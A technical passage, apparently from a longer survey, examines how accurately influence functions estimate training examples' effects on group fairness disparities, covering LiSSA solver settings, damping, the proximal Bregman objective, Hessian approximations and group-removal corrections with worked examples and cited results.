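The eigenvalue estimates for the two image classifiers should also be used with caution. For ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu's appendix gives a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues) of 25,500, but the trace is 14,500. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a matrix with no negative eigenvalues can't have a Frobenius norm larger than its trace. ResNet-50 has the same problem. The error bound for the random-matrix method is a multiple of the Frobenius norm divided by √d. For ResNet-18, 25,500/√5,000 is about 360, which is more than the estimated eigenvalue. Anyone using these estimates should leave a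 margin when choosing η.

To test the batch rule, Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10, averaging ten runs for the smallest. They computed influence on 500 test images and measured how the scores at different steps correlated. The correlation approached 1 faster with the two larger batches, even though ten runs with a batch of 10 use as much data as one run with a batch of 100. This supports larger batches, but the test only measures whether the scores have stopped changing, and stable scores can still be wrong. They report that the smallest batch converged more slowly but did not diverge, so the minimum batch size in their rule looks like a safe choice rather than a sharp limit.

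### Small damping takes many more steps

In directions with almost no curvature, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, which is close to 1. About 14% of the error remains after 2/(ηλ) steps, and reducing it to 1% takes 2.3 times as many steps.

Cutting the damping λ for ResNet-18 from 5 to 0.01 barely changes η, but it raises 2/(ηλ) from about 110 to 54,000 before rounding. With η = 0.003, 2/(ηλ) rises from 133 to 67,000. Klochkov and Liu therefore describe LiSSA as feasible for large models when the damping is large enough.

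For a single disparity, 54,000 steps may still be practical. With batches of 100, they require 5.4 million single-example Hessian-vector products, or a little over four passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Sampling noise can also increase when the error shrinks slowly, because noise from earlier steps persists. The single-run bound accounts for this by dividing the noise term by δ. With the recommended settings, 1/δ is about 28 at λ = 5 and 13,500 at λ = 0.01. Klochkov and Liu's simplified bound omits this factor, so it includes only the noise from a single update. The factor is a worst case, but it means that a batch large enough to prevent divergence may still be too small for accurate scores.

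Fisher and colleagues compare how many single-example products different solvers need to reach a squared error of ε when the loss is convex. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the counts are:

| Solver | Products |
|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | n√κ log(1/ε) |
| Stochastic gradient descent | σ²/ε + κ log(1/ε) |
| Variance-reduced gradient descent | (n + κ) log(1/ε) |

σ² measures the sampling noise, and κ is the largest possible curvature of any one example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian. The number of products needed by stochastic gradient descent, and so by LiSSA, doesn't grow with the size of the training set. But halving the permitted error doubles its noise term, whereas the other two methods need only a fixed number of extra products. LiSSA is therefore best suited to getting a rough answer on a large training set. The variance-reduced method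 occasionally makes a full pass over the data and uses it to cancel most of the noise from individual examples.

Making the solver more accurate is also only worthwhile up to a point. Fisher and colleagues show that part of the total error comes from having a finite training set, and running the solver longer cannot remove it.

### Stopping early acts like damping

Start the solver at u = 0 with no damping. After t steps, it has multiplied the component of v along an eigenvector with curvature h by

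(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)/h

This is close to the correct value, 1/h, when ηht is large, and close to ηt when ηht is small, however flat the direction is. Damping has a similar effect, because it replaces 1/h with 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ in a flat direction. Stopping after t steps is therefore roughly equivalent to damping with λ = 1/(ηt).

The table compares the two in the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, where the correct fairness influence is +0.80:

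| Steps | Influence, no damping | Matching damping, 1/(ηt) | Influence with that damping, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 23 | +0.01 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 100 | +0.43 | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| 500 | +0.79 | 0.02 | +0.63 |

With fewer than 23 steps, the influence has the wrong sign. The earlier calculation needed one fewer step because it started at r = v.

The equivalence also explains why T has to be of order 1/(ηλ). With fewer steps, early stopping matters more than the chosen damping. If someone sets λ = 0.01 for ResNet-18 and stops after 150 steps with η = 0.003, the flat directions behave as if the damping were about 2.

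The usual check on a linear solver, the size of the residual (H + λI)u − v, can miss this error. The residual multiplies the error in each direction by the curvature there, so it understates errors in flat directions. After 23 steps in the example, the residual is only 16% as long as v, but the influence is less than a hundredth of its correct value. A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the examples' scores change.

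In experiments by Bao and colleagues on a small language model, agreement between LiSSA's ranking and their reference ranking rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing time. Doubling the number of steps lets the solver resolve directions with about half the curvature, so one would expect steady gains per doubling if the curvatures of the directions that matter span many orders of magnitude.

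### When the scale changes the damping

In Klochkov and Liu's update, η multiplies both the Hessian and the damping, so changing η leaves the final answer alone. Code can also state the scale as a divisor s and apply a damping setting d separately:

x ← v + (1 − d)x − H̃x/s

with a division by s at the end. With the full Hessian, x stops changing when dx + Hx/s = v. Multiplying by s gives (H + s·d·I)x = s·v, so the final result is

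x/s = (H + s·d·I)⁻¹v

The effective damping is the scaling factor s times the damping setting d. With d = 0.01, it is 0.25 at s = 25 and 100 at s = 10,000. In the two-parameter example, true damping of 0.01 gives a fairness influence of +0.71. This code gives +0.09 at s = 25 and −0.02 at s = 10,000, so raising s to prevent divergence reverses the sign of the influence.

The fault is easy to overlook because the solver appears to work well. In the flattest directions, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − d per step regardless of s. With d = 0.01, less than 1% remains after 500 steps, so a larger s seems to stop divergence without slowing the solver. But it also changes the answer by increasing the effective damping. For ResNet-18, effective damping of 100 would exceed the curvature in all but at most 145 of the 11 million directions, judging by the trace, so most of the score would be a plain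 dot product of gradients.

Such code gives damping of λ when d is set to λ/s. Someone unsure which form a program uses can double s, run the program to convergence again and check that the scores stay the same.

### When the size of the scores matters

Forgetting the final multiplication by η is harmless if the scores are only used to choose the 100 most influential examples for inspection or to remove every example with a positive score. But too much damping, too few steps and noise from small batches can reorder the examples, because they alter some directions more than others.

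The scale of the scores matters for predicting how far a disparity will fall. It also matters for combining scores from separate solves, since an error in the scale of one solve changes how much that solve contributes to the total.

In *FairIF*, Wang and colleagues use the sizes to choose new training weights. If aᵢ is the influence of example i on the gap in true positive rates and εᵢ is its change in weight, they make

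(current gap + Σ aᵢεᵢ)²

small, together with a matching term for true negative rates and a penalty on large weight changes. Suppose someone omitted the final multiplication by η = 0.003. Every aᵢ would be 333 times too large, so without the penalty the chosen weight changes would be 333 times too small. By the linear estimate, retraining would then narrow a gap of 0.1000 only to 0.9970 of its size, or 0.0997.

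Sattigeri and colleagues use inverse Hessian-vector products to edit the model's parameters, so they also need the products to have the right size. If the size is wrong, the multiplier they tune on validation data can correct it.

### What published settings leave out

A reader needs the solver, damping, scale, batch size and number of steps to reproduce a set of scores. The table compares the settings from Sattigeri and colleagues' fairness paper with those from Klochkov and Liu's experiment on paraphrased sentences:

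| Use | Solver | Damping | Scale | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sattigeri and colleagues, fairness scores | IHVP-WoodFisher | "Small", no value stated | Best of seven multipliers | One gradient per step | Not stated |
| Sattigeri and colleagues, accuracy test | Neumann series | Not stated | s = 25 | Not stated | 1,000 |
| Klochkov and Liu, paraphrases | LiSSA | 5 | η = 0.003 | 4 passages of 512 tokens | 1,000 |

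The gaps in the accuracy test make its effective damping uncertain. If the solver used no damping, stopping after 1,000 steps with s = 25 would act like damping of 0.025. If the solver used the update with a separate d of 0.01, the effective damping would be 0.25, ten times as large.

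## Why estimates miss the real effect of an example in deep networks

An accurate inverse Hessian-vector product does not make a fairness influence right. Training a deep network again without an example may change the gap by a quite different amount, for any of these reasons:

| Source of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Training stopped early | The parameters are not at a minimum, so further training moves them whether or not an example is missing |
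| Non-convex loss | The loss has many minima, and retraining from scratch can reach a different one |
| Linearisation | The formula follows a straight line, but the minimum moves along a curve |
| Damping | The estimate includes a penalty on moving the parameters, which ordinary retraining lacks |
| Substituted curvature matrix | The Gauss-Newton Hessian, or something cruder, replaces the true Hessian |
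| Solver | Too few steps or too small a batch leaves an error in the product |
| Randomness of retraining | A new initialisation or data order changes the model even when the data stay the same |

Hampel's sleep figures show the effect of stopping training early. Their mean is 1.58, and removing the outlier lowers it by 0.34, to 1.24. Suppose training had stopped when the estimate was 1.50. Finishing the training without the outlier would then lower the estimate by only 0.26, because finishing it with the outlier would have raised the estimate by 0.08. Isolating the outlier's effect requires comparing two runs of equal length, one with the outlier and one without.

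### The evidence that influence functions are fragile

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates agreed well with retraining in a network of 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held more widely. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and a network with one hidden layer of five units, which was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They removed one training flower at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and recorded the loss on the test flower that the original model had predicted worst. The rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in this loss was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001. The predicted parameter shifts were then much further from the real ones than with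 weight decay.

Estimates were less accurate in larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units cut the correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell considerably at a depth of eight layers. The solver was not the main cause, since a stochastic solver scored only slightly below the exact Hessian. Basu and colleagues partly blame curvature, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth. But the formula works well when curvature is high and constant, so higher curvature explains the errors only if curvature also changes faster in deeper networks.

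They then tested image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. These are the rank correlations with retraining:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
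| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a rank correlation below about 0.31 is hard to tell from chance, so neither ResNet shows clear agreement on MNIST. Weight decay does not reliably help, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure also comes from a single test image, and for the small CNN, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image.

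The effect of a training image is also easier to estimate when the image is among the most influential. When Basu and colleagues picked images around the 30th percentile of influence instead, the correlations between estimated and actual effects fell sharply. Removing every example with a positive score means relying on many of these less accurate estimates.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. As a control, the original model was trained for the same two extra epochs (passes over the data) without removing any images. Its loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one training image among 1.2 million would rarely have an effect that large, so the low correlations may reflect problems with the retraining as much as errors in the estimates.

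### Noise in the retraining check

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They blame the validation procedure for much of the apparent fragility. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

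Epifano and colleagues' Iris result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they computed influence from only the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the loss is convex in those parameters, so depth could do little to make the estimates less accurate. Their correlations fell sharply on larger networks and data sets too.

Random variation between training runs limits how well any estimate can match the measured changes. If this variation is three times as large as the spread of the examples' real effects, even perfect estimates will have a correlation of only 0.32 with those changes.

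The estimated effect of a single example on a group disparity is especially hard to check by retraining. Suppose the disparity varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing the example narrows it by 0.0008 on average. It would take about 1,250 independent runs with the example and 1,250 without it for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Holding the initialisation and data order fixed reduces the noise. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) resumes training from a stored optimiser state in the same data order, so only the data weights differ between runs. It compares the outcomes with an exact derivative computed through the training process. That derivative exists only if training is smooth, so whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. The result also describes only one run. A lender who retrains next month with a new random seed wants to know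 the average effect over seeds, which can differ.

### The proximal Bregman objective

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions in neural networks give accurate answers to a different question. Write θˢ for the trained parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum, and f(θ, x_k) for the network's outputs on example k. Influence functions approximate the parameters that minimise

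(1/n) Σ D_k(f(θ, x_k), f(θˢ, x_k)) + ε ℓ(z_i, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D_k is the Bregman divergence. With ℓ_k for the loss on example k as a function of the outputs y,

D_k(y, yˢ) = ℓ_k(y) − ℓ_k(yˢ) − ∇ℓ_k(yˢ)·(y − yˢ)

Bae and colleagues use the term "proximal Bregman response function" for the function that maps ε to the minimising parameters. Klochkov and Liu call it a retraining function.

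The Bregman term keeps the network's predictions close to their current values. For cross-entropy, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities, which does not depend on the true label. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, and the applicant defaulted. Lowering the prediction to 60% would reduce the ordinary loss from 1.20 to 0.92, so ordinary training would favour the change. But the Bregman term would rise from 0 to 0.02, whether the applicant defaulted or repaid.

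The middle term changes the weight of example i, and the last is the damping penalty.

At ε = 0 the other two terms are zero at θˢ and cannot be negative, so θˢ is a minimum of the new objective even if training stopped early. Differentiating the minimum with respect to ε then gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ g_i

where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The rest of the true Hessian disappears because the slope of each D_k with respect to the outputs is zero at θˢ. So G is usually described as an approximation, but for this objective it is the exact curvature.

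For the sleep figures, with training stopped at 1.50 and no damping, removing the outlier from this objective lowers the estimate by 0.344. Full retraining lowers it by a similar amount, 0.336, so the objective has filtered out the effect of unfinished training. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.31.

### How large each part of the gap was

Bae and colleagues moved from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate in five steps:

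1. **Warm-start gap:** start from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation.
2. **Proximity gap:** add the damping penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap:** replace the training loss with the Bregman term.
4. **Linearisation error:** replace the network's outputs with linear approximations and the loss with a quadratic one.
5. **Solver error:** replace the exact solution with LiSSA's.

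They did this for 20 random training examples per model and measured how far each step moved the network's outputs, averaged over the training set. Outputs differ in scale between models, so the sizes are comparable only along a row:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
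| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the neural networks, linearisation and the solver contributed little compared with the other steps. The figures for each step cannot be read as shares of a total, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Even a linearisation or solver error of 0.001 could be large relative to the effect of removing one example from the proximal objective, because the removal barely changes the outputs.

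Bae and colleagues compared estimated changes in test loss with actual ones across five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from the original initialisation and between −0.51 and 0.58 for continued training. They were between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal objective, which is the method's own target. LeNet had the lowest correlation on that objective, and VGG13 and ResNet-20 had 0.77 and 0.76, so the ranking was far from perfect even there.

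These results are much worse than Basu and colleagues' for small networks, partly because Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which have tiny effects that noise easily hides. The two papers' findings also differ on how much the starting point for retraining matters. Basu and colleagues reported similar results when retraining from scratch and from the finished parameters, whereas the warm-start gap was among the largest that Bae and colleagues measured.

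More weight decay shrank all five gaps, and longer training shrank the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had less linearisation error, but depth had no strong effect. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Damping can therefore make an estimate look more accurate when compared with the proximal objective but less accurate when compared with retraining.

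### What this leaves open for fairness

The reply shows that the calculation usually approximates the quantity its mathematics describes. For a disparity, the proximal question is how the gap would change if we made this model fit one record less closely while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. The estimate therefore suits small edits to the existing parameters. Deleting records and retraining from scratch produces a different model, and in the tests above the estimates had almost no correlation with the results of such retraining.

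Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, which is reasonable when the aim is to understand one example. To deal with it, they tried a two-stage form of leave-one-out retraining. On four data sets, its results had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with the influence estimates, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary continued training. So part of the failure comes from the retraining method the estimates are compared with.

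The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss because, if retraining ends at a different minimum, people face the retrained model's disparity even if the estimate was meant to describe something else. The leave-one-out runs from the original initialisation also lasted 50% longer than the original training. A lender who kept to the original schedule would avoid some of the non-convergence gap, but the model could still reach a different minimum.

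These experiments measured losses and outputs, so their error sizes don't carry over directly to a disparity. If extra training raises everyone's approval probability equally, the gap between groups doesn't change, so that error cancels. Much of an example's real effect may cancel in the same way, leaving only a small difference between groups to detect.

Using a smooth surrogate adds a mismatch that better solvers cannot fix. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in estimating a quantity from differences between the quantities being estimated. They trained a regularised logistic regression, whose loss has only one minimum, on pictures of clothing. Even with exact calculations, the ranking of training examples changed markedly when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss. Rankings also differed between removing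 an example and giving it more weight. A fairness influence can therefore be exact for the gap in mean probabilities and still misrank examples by their effect on the gap in approvals.

Influence scores also go out of date when a model is retrained, because each score depends on the gradients and curvature at one set of parameters. For this reason, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids comparing scores between checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

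### LiSSA against the proximal objective

Klochkov and Liu used the proximal objective to check LiSSA at a larger scale. They randomly chose 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet, and computed the influence of each training image on each test image in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They then fine-tuned the network on the proximal objective for each training image and measured the actual changes.

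The two methods gave closely matching values for some training images, values too close to zero to compare for others, and large values that did not match for the rest. Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning moved these networks too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

If that explanation is right, the approximation should be even less accurate for real removals. The experiment increased each training image's weight by only 10⁻⁸, whereas removing an image from ImageNet changes its weight by about 8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 80 times as much. Sampling noise in either calculation could also explain some of the disagreement.

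The close matches support the quadratic approximation, but they cannot show whether the solver ran for long enough. Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA and gradient descent on the proximal objective with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. Near the trained parameters, the two methods make the same updates, apart from a constant factor. With the recommended settings for ResNet-18, about a tenth of the error in the flattest directions remains in both calculations after 150 steps.

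### Errors from the curvature matrix

*Better Hessians Matter* returns to real retraining as the benchmark. It compares the true Hessian with four increasingly crude approximations: the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a block-diagonal version that ignores interactions between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.

The experiments used 1,617 training images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and small networks with smooth tanh units. They measured quality by the linear datamodeling score over 100 random halves of the data. Averaging 50 runs for each half removed most of the noise but required training 5,000 models per setting.

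The error of an approximate Hessian Ĥ was the average over training gradients v of

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

Across training times, depths and widths, matrices with lower approximation error generally gave better influence scores. The true Hessian performed about as well as the Gauss-Newton Hessian or better. Next came the block-diagonal matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence.

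For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table gives each step's share of the added error and of the lost quality after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs:

| Step | Error: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Quality lost: 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
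| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

According to the paper's abstract, most of the error and most of the lost quality come from K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues. The paper's tables support this for the error in many settings, but not for quality, where the uncorrected eigenvalues never accounted for more than 46% of what was lost. Early in training, most of the lost quality came from switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. After 1,000 epochs, the largest part came from ignoring interactions between layers.

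The error measure probably explains some of the mismatch. Multiplying by H shrinks errors in flat directions, as it does in a solver's residual. In the two-parameter example, overestimating the flat curvature as 0.2 gives an error of 1% for the disparity gradient but cuts the fairness influence from 0.80 to 0.30. Overestimating the steep curvature as 20 gives an error of 24% but raises the influence only to 0.90.

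The early-training result also shows that the choice of target matters. After 10 epochs, the true Hessian predicted real retraining much better than the Gauss-Newton Hessian, even though the latter is exact for the proximal objective. For a single disparity in a well-trained network, the results support using an iterative solver that keeps the interactions between layers, if there is time to run it to convergence. However, the networks were tiny, and the experiments used no damping and discarded eigenvalues with absolute values below 0.0001, so the shares could differ in other settings.

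The study averaged over seeds, so it also offers more hopeful evidence about retraining from scratch. Better curvature estimates improved its predictions of real retraining, which would not be expected if influence scores described only the proximal objective. But the predictions were for half the data at a time, not single examples.

### Tests on language models

Repeatedly retraining the largest models takes too much compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the proximal objective as its target and used the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. Tests against real retraining still mostly use small models. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* relies on 100 existing training runs of GPT-2, each on half of a small text collection.

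In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions give high scores to the right kind of example. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the full model preferred the correct sentence, they could trace that preference to the removed data. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those data highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Their relevance varied with the task, model size and method. A record with a high fairness influence may likewise share some incidental feature with the records that cause the gap.

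In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents appeared in the top 50. A low score may still correctly predict the effect of removing a single document, because losing one may make little difference when 49 others teach the same fact.

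They also found a weakness in the usual training gradient. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of the log-odds by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, so at p = 0.99 only 1% of it remains. Using the log-odds gradient instead improved results in retraining tests on a separate set of facts by up to 4.9 times. This departs from the influence formula, since the model was minimising cross-entropy. It may help because an example that the model fits confidently has almost no gradient while similar examples remain in the training data, but would matter much more if those were removed. The same could happen with fairness influence, where a hundred similar loan records that together widen the gap between groups may each score close to zero.

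## Errors from removing many examples and from measuring small groups

A correction for a group disparity usually changes hundreds or thousands of training examples at once. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates for single examples in neural networks often differ substantially from the results of retraining. Adding up these estimates introduces another error, because removing one example changes the influence of the others. The measured disparity is also uncertain when the validation or test data include few people from one group.

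### Why influences don't simply add up

Suppose we remove a set U of k examples, and write g_U for the sum of their training gradients. Adding up their single influences predicts that the disparity changes by

A = −(1/n) Σ I_i = (1/n) mᵀH⁻¹g_U

This treats the curvature H as fixed, which also caused the error in Hampel's sleep figures. A Newton step instead uses the curvature that remains after each removed example takes its own Hessian, H_i, with it:

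(1/n) mᵀ(H − (1/n) Σ H_i)⁻¹ g_U

Expanding the inverse as a series gives A, followed by a second-order term:

B = (1/n²) Σ Σ mᵀH⁻¹H_iH⁻¹g_j

The double sum runs over every pair of removed examples, i and j. A grows in proportion to k/n and B in proportion to (k/n)², so B is negligible when removing one example in 50,000 but not when removing a tenth of the data. Both formulas still ignore the third derivatives of the loss and the curvature of the disparity.

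The two-parameter example from earlier shows how large the error can be. Its curvatures are 10 and 0.1, and one training example has a fairness influence of +0.8. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 training examples have that same gradient, and that their average curvature is 10 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one. They then supply half of all the curvature in the flat direction, and removing them cuts it from 0.1 to 0.05. If the gap starts at 0.100, the estimates are:

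| Estimate | Change in the gap | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Added influences, A | −0.080 | 0.020 |
| With the second-order term, A + B | −0.128 | −0.028 |
| Newton step | −0.178 | −0.078 |

A negative gap means the other group has the advantage. Someone who relied on the sum of the individual influences would expect to remove most of the disparity, but would instead reverse it.

The Newton estimate needs a new inverse for every set, so it is impractical for comparing thousands of sets. Using it to check one chosen set before retraining takes only one more inverse Hessian-vector product, with m as the vector and the Hessian computed on the remaining examples.

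Adding influences can also lead to removing too many examples. Sattigeri and colleagues prove that removing every example with a positive score minimises the linear estimate of the disparity. But that estimate can fall far below zero, which an absolute gap can't do, so removing all of these examples can overshoot even if every score is exact. They found that removing only the most influential examples worked better, and they expect the linear approximation to get worse as more examples are removed.

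### How added influences compare with retraining

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the accuracy of adding up individual examples' influences, using logistic regression with weight decay. They used five data sets: 20,000 hospital patients, 4,137 emails, 1,800 photographs, 55,000 handwritten digits, and 24,177 texts about whether a chemical causes a disease. From each data set, they built 1,700 subsets, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples.

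They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing subsets whose members would have similar effects on the model. Some subsets contained examples that shared a feature value or had similar features or gradients. Others contained examples with large positive or large negative influence on a test example's loss. They also drew random subsets, some from one class and some from all classes. They then retrained the model without each subset and recorded how much this changed the model's raw score for a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the removed examples.

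Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. Some of this agreement probably comes from the hundredfold range of subset sizes, since larger subsets tend to have larger predicted and actual effects.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. Predictions usually had the right sign but were too small, as in the two-parameter example, except for subsets whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. That loss is convex, so linear extrapolation overstates how far it will fall. A disparity built from predicted probabilities is neither convex nor concave, so the direction of the error is less predictable.

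Koh and colleagues explain the underestimation most clearly for a set of identical examples. Removing them has an effect of

A / (1 − c)

according to the Newton step, where c is their share of the curvature in their own direction. At c = 0.1 the added influences are about 10% too small, and at c = 0.9 they are too small by a factor of ten. The error is therefore largest when few other examples resemble the removed ones. This is a particular concern for fairness, because a small group may supply most of the curvature in the directions that distinguish its members.

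If c differs between subsets, their ranking can also change, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the two estimates had opposite signs. Estimates of the change in a disparity can also have opposite signs. If the flat component of m in the two-parameter example were 0.03 instead of 0.2, added influences would predict that the gap widens by 0.005, while the Newton step would predict that it narrows by 0.008.

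Influence estimates were more accurate on real data. When each subset contained the examples one crowdworker wrote for a language task, the rank correlation with retraining was still between 0.77 and 0.86. Influence tends to overstate the effect of adding examples, the opposite of its error for removals. The estimate for a reweighting that raises some weights and lowers others can therefore contain both kinds of error.

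### The second-order correction in linear models and in networks

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction that includes the interactions between pairs. When a fraction α of the data is removed, they spread its weight over the remaining examples. Applied to a disparity, their estimate of the change is

[(1 − 2α)A + B] / (1 − α)²

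For the two-parameter example, with α = 0.1, this gives −0.138, a little closer to the Newton step than A + B.

The paper's main theorem adds the first-order and second-order terms, which is correct when examples are given extra weight. When examples are removed, only the first-order term changes sign. Reversing the sign of the whole sum would wrongly give −0.040 in this example instead of −0.138.

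In logistic regression, the correction improved the estimates, especially when many examples were removed. Basu and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial points and on handwritten digits, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training data and measuring the change in loss on a misclassified test example. On the artificial data, the second-order estimate stayed fairly close to the result of retraining even with 60% removed. On the digits, it raised the correlation with retraining by over 55% when half of the examples were removed. The gain was small for small random sets, but at least 15% when the removed examples all came from one class.

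These gains largely disappeared in a neural network with two hidden layers. With damping of 0.01 and 10% to 50% of the digits removed, both estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimate was only marginally better. This is a poor result for a small network, though the loss on one test example is a noisy target. Agreement was higher in the earlier tests on random halves of the data, which averaged many training runs.

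The difference between the two kinds of model is expected, because a pair term corrects for the curvature lost with the removed examples but can't account for retraining that ends at another minimum. Koh and colleagues also bound the error of the Newton step by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of removed examples and is divided by the cube of the smallest curvature, including weight decay. In a network with many nearly flat directions, that bound is too large to be useful.

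Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, apply second-order influence directly to group disparities. Their system, Gopher, searches for sets of training examples that a short description can identify, such as husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. They say second-order estimates can be relatively poor for large portions of the data but are typically much better for coherent sets like these. They define a set's responsibility for a disparity by retraining:

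(gap before − gap after retraining without the set) / gap before

A set of training examples counts as a root cause only if retraining without it shrinks the gap but does not push it below zero. If the Newton step is right, the 100 examples in the two-parameter case would not qualify.

### When the surrogate improves but decisions stay the same

Even a perfect prediction of the smooth surrogate may say little about decisions. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5, and each group has ten applicants:

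| | Approved | Refused | Approval rate | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 at 0.90 | 4 at 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Group B, before | 4 at 0.80 | 6 at 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Group B, after | 4 at 0.95 | 6 at 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The correction cuts the gap in mean probability from 0.22 to 0.01, but no one in group B newly qualifies for a loan, and the gap in approval rates is still 0.20.

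Conversely, moving two of group B's applicants from 0.49 to 0.51 would change its approval rate by 0.20 but its mean probability by only 0.004. The gap in actual decisions should therefore determine how many examples to remove and whether the correction worked.

### The sampling error of a gap

A measured gap also depends on who happens to be in the sample. If the two groups have n₁ and n₂ people and rates r₁ and r₂, the standard error of the difference between the rates is

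√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

If one group has 200 people and a rate of 0.5, and another has 2,000 people and a rate of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is √(0.00125 + 0.000045), or about 0.036. A 95% interval is then the measured gap plus or minus roughly 0.07. The smaller group accounts for 97% of the variance, so quadrupling its size would almost halve the standard error, while doubling the larger group would barely reduce it. For equal opportunity, n₁ and n₂ count only the people with a positive outcome, who may be a small part of each group.

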